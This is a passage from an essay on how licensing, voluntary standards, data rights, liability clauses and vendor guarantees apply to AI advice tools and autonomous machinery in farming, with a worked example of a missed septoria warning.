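### What a licence means for a chatbot

A chatbot can't be licensed, so the legal requirements depend on how people use it. In the simplest case, a licensed adviser asks a chatbot to draft a recommendation, checks the draft and signs it. The adviser is then responsible for the recommendation, regardless of who or what drafted it.

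A company that sends recommendations directly to growers is in a more difficult position, because a chatbot that names a product and a dose for a particular field is arguably making a recommendation. The rule would mean little if software were exempt. The company could reply that it only provides information, as a textbook does, but that is much less plausible for "spray this field on Tuesday" than for an explanation of how a fungicide works. To be safe, a developer could let the chatbot explain labels and diseases freely and send anything specific to a licensed person.

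That person would have to review many messages. As in the Ghanaian pilot, a signature shows who is responsible but not whether they read the draft. A regulator could learn more by sampling signed recommendations and visiting the fields.

The licence also protects growers less when the advice is not to spray. Such advice may not count as a recommendation to use a pesticide, so it might leave no signed record, even though it could cost the grower much more than an unnecessary treatment.

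Public services can set similar safeguards for themselves. India's Kisan Call Centres, a free government phone service for farmers, employ agriculture graduates to answer questions in local languages, and their published procedure is to refer questions they can't answer to more senior specialists. A chatbot could quite easily refer questions to specialists too, as long as it can detect which ones it can't answer correctly. However, these operating rules don't give a farmer a right to compensation if the answer is wrong.

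### Standards and codes that nobody has to follow

Voluntary standards fill in details that laws leave open. ISO (2024) has published design principles for partly and fully autonomous farm machinery, including guidance on what manufacturers should tell users about remaining risks. As Hipp (2024) quotes it, the standard defines autonomous mode as one in which the machine performs its tasks "without operator interaction". Manufacturers have also been drafting a more detailed standard for machines that work the soil. Under EU law, following a standard can become a recognised way to show that a machine meets the legal requirements.

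Australia's *Code of Practice Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) helps farms and manufacturers meet their duties under the country's model work health and safety laws. Both may use another method if it is at least as safe. A farmer who doesn't follow the code still has to meet those duties, and would need a good explanation after an accident.

This flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, since an industry group can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a law. It also leaves more of the judgement to the farmer. A large grain business can assess whether its own method is as safe as the code's, but a family farm will probably rely on the dealer.

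### Who controls the data

A grower needs past weather readings, field maps and machine records to check whether advice was good. The EU Data Act, whose main rules have applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products, such as tractors, milking robots and weather stations, a right to the readily available data from their equipment. They can get it free, in a format that other software can read, and can ask the company to send it to someone else, such as an independent agronomist. Connected products put on the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed to make this access easy.

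A "user" doesn't have to own the device, so a farmer who rents a weather station could qualify. That would help the Danish weather start-up's customers keep their records.

The right mainly covers raw data, not the conclusions a company's own software draws from it. In the septoria example, the farmer could probably get the station's rain and leaf-wetness readings but not the model that turned them into a green signal. The farmer could use the readings to check the signal if the model's rule were published, as the Kiel university model's is, but otherwise the readings would show only that the station had stayed dry.

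The Data Act also doesn't settle who owns farm data, a question that mattered a great deal to the American crop advisers in Gardezi's study. It requires the company to have a contract with the user before using the non-personal data, but a farmer may give that permission by accepting the standard terms when the tractor arrives.

The American Farm Bureau's voluntary 2014 principles state that farmers own the information their farms generate, and a voluntary European code from 2018 gives the farmer a leading role in controlling access to it. Neither binds a company that hasn't adopted it, so farmers should check whether their contract makes the same promises. The codes barely cover hired workers. An article in *Choices* argues that workers' knowledge helps build automated systems, and that researchers should get their informed consent because those systems may replace them.

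### Who can switch the service off

Most farm software is sold by subscription, so the vendor can normally cut off access when the contract ends, and sometimes earlier. Companies can also disable some machines remotely. In 2022, after Russian forces took John Deere equipment from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, somebody locked it remotely. A similar lock, applied during a billing dispute, could stop a farmer's harvest.

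Data rights can give farmers a copy of their records, but they do little to keep a combine running if the service stops. A farmer would do better to ask for three terms before signing: the service continues until the end of the season, the machine still works by hand if the subscription lapses, and the vendor gives notice before changing a model. The notice term is easy to forget, but it matters because an update can change what a signal means. An individual farmer has little power to negotiate these terms, but a cooperative or a large contractor may succeed.

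### A missed disease: who pays?

Duan and Fleming-Muñoz, in *AI isn't likely to wipe out all farming jobs*, point out that a missed crop disease can cost a farmer a season's income, and that farmers and advisers bear such losses while AI systems don't. For example, an English grower with 50 hectares of wheat might decide not to spray because a tool shows a green signal, meaning a low risk of septoria. If the signal is wrong because the nearest weather station missed a storm, the disease could destroy a fifth of the expected yield of 9 tonnes a hectare.

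At £200 a tonne, the lost wheat is worth £18,000. If skipping the spray saved £50 a hectare, the net loss is £15,500. If the app costs £5 a hectare and its terms limit the vendor's liability to one year's fees, a grower who wins a claim would receive £250, or 1.6% of the net loss. Limits of this kind are common in software contracts.

A farmer who loses a crop after an app wrongly signals that no spray is needed bears the loss immediately. To recover it, the farmer must prove that the signal was wrong and that a spray would have saved the crop. The second is hard to prove without a treated strip in the same field. If the app's instructions included weekly inspections, the vendor will ask whether the farmer made them. Terms often add that the final decision is the farmer's. The legal effect is to leave the loss with the farmer, although the clause reads as respect for the farmer's judgement.

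**An adviser** who recommended skipping the spray is easier to hold responsible. In general, a professional adviser must show reasonable skill and care but doesn't promise a good harvest. The dispute would be about whether a competent agronomist would have known about the storm or walked the field. An adviser who relied on a respected app without looking at the crop might be negligent in one district but following normal practice in another. Fear of such claims gives advisers another reason to overrule green signals.

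The vendor may not have made the error, because one firm may have supplied the weather data, another the disease model and a third the app. Gardezi, Joshi and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands" in *Artificial intelligence in farming* (2023), and report that existing agreements between farmers and technology companies don't properly set out who is responsible.

Courts don't always enforce limits on liability. In 1983 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled for a farm that had paid about £200 for cabbage seed and lost a crop worth more than £61,000 because the seed was the wrong kind and defective. The seller's terms limited its liability to the price of the seed, but the judges found it unfair for the seller to rely on that limit, partly because it could have insured against such claims without raising its prices much.

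A grower whose disease signal failed could use the same argument, but the facts would support it less well. A field of useless cabbages is clearly not what the farmer ordered, whereas a green signal may have been a reasonable forecast that turned out badly. A model that is right 95% of the time will lead to such losses even when no one has been careless.

New EU product-liability rules won't help this kind of farmer much either. They treat software as a product and apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, and the rules don't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, such as a commercial wheat crop, so somebody injured by a faulty robot would have a much better claim than somebody who lost a harvest because of a faulty forecast.

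### Compensation if you follow the advice

A guarantee, such as BASF's compensation for failed xarvio advice, avoids most of these arguments because the farmer doesn't have to prove negligence. It also gives the vendor a reason to improve the model, since the vendor pays when the advice fails. It especially helps farmers who couldn't have spotted the error.

The trouble starts when a farmer does spot one. Suppose that following a wrong green signal costs 10 units and spraying unnecessarily costs 1, as in the earlier example. A grower who thinks the signal has a probability *q* of being wrong should spray anyway if 10*q* is more than 1 − *q*. If the vendor covers a share *k* of the loss, but only for growers who followed the advice, the grower gains from spraying only if

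*q* > 1 / (10(1 − *k*) + 1)

| Share of the loss the vendor covers (*k*) | How likely an error must seem before the grower overrides |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| All | Never worth overriding |

If the grower remembers the storm and puts the chance of an error at 25%, following the signal has an expected cost of 2.5 units. Spraying costs 0.75, so it is better for the grower and vendor together. But with 80% cover, the grower's own share of the 2.5 is only 0.5, which is less than the cost of spraying, so the grower does better by keeping quiet and following the advice. The guarantee has removed a useful human check by making it sensible for the grower to over-rely on the advice.

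The vendor loses most from this, so it has a reason to fix it. The vendor could let growers report a doubt, with a photograph or a rain reading, and keep their cover if an agronomist agrees to the change. In the example, allowing the spray would save the vendor 2 units of expected compensation, more than the spray would cost. Without such an arrangement, a guarantee works best for farmers with little knowledge to add and wastes the knowledge of experienced ones.

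A company that sells both advice and fungicide also has an incentive to recommend more sprays, which would reduce its compensation bill and increase its sales. The Kiel trials showed no sign that xarvio did this, but they weren't designed to test the effect of a guarantee.

### Should the rules be stricter?

Stricter rules are easiest to justify when they protect people who never agreed to the risk. Someone walking across a field can't read a robot's terms of service or negotiate with its manufacturer. Farmers who depend on a single source of advice also need protection. Companies also have more reason to prevent failures when they know they will be held responsible for them.

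Manufacturers are more worried about cost. CEMA (2024), which represents Europe's farm machinery industry, warned that the AI Act's broad definitions could burden manufacturers unnecessarily. In January 2026, industry groups jointly asked for more time to meet the machinery law's cybersecurity requirements (CEMA, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, 2026). European trade unions objected. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, they argued that the dangers of remote access were not new, and that companies that had done nothing so far wouldn't act if given more time.

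The unions have a point, and the attack on the Swiss dairy farm shows why security matters to farmers as well as workers. But rules can also take effect before anyone knows how to comply with them. The European Union acknowledged that delays in preparing technical standards had made the AI Act a heavier burden than expected. Large manufacturers can afford lawyers to deal with that uncertainty, while a start-up with a good weeding robot may give up or sell to one of them. If a new machine would have kept workers away from pesticide, delaying it also leaves them exposed for longer.

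Another objection to rules that require human approval is that the person approving may take the blame for a system they barely control. The article in Choices describes this position as the "moral crumple zone". In farming, this person could easily be a hired supervisor watching four machines or an extension officer who has to approve hundreds of messages. Farmworkers in the United States also have fewer legal protections than most other workers, so the supervisor may find it hard to refuse.

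This objection is strong against rules that require only a signature, but weaker against the European machinery rules, which require the machine to protect people even if the supervisor does nothing. For advice, a law could require vendors to report how often their recommendations fail and how many deliberately planted errors their reviewers catch. Vendors would complain about the cost, with some justification, but a test with 30 planted errors is far cheaper than having someone read every message. Article 14 requires no such test, so a provider could give its reviewers every power on the list without finding out whether they catch errors.
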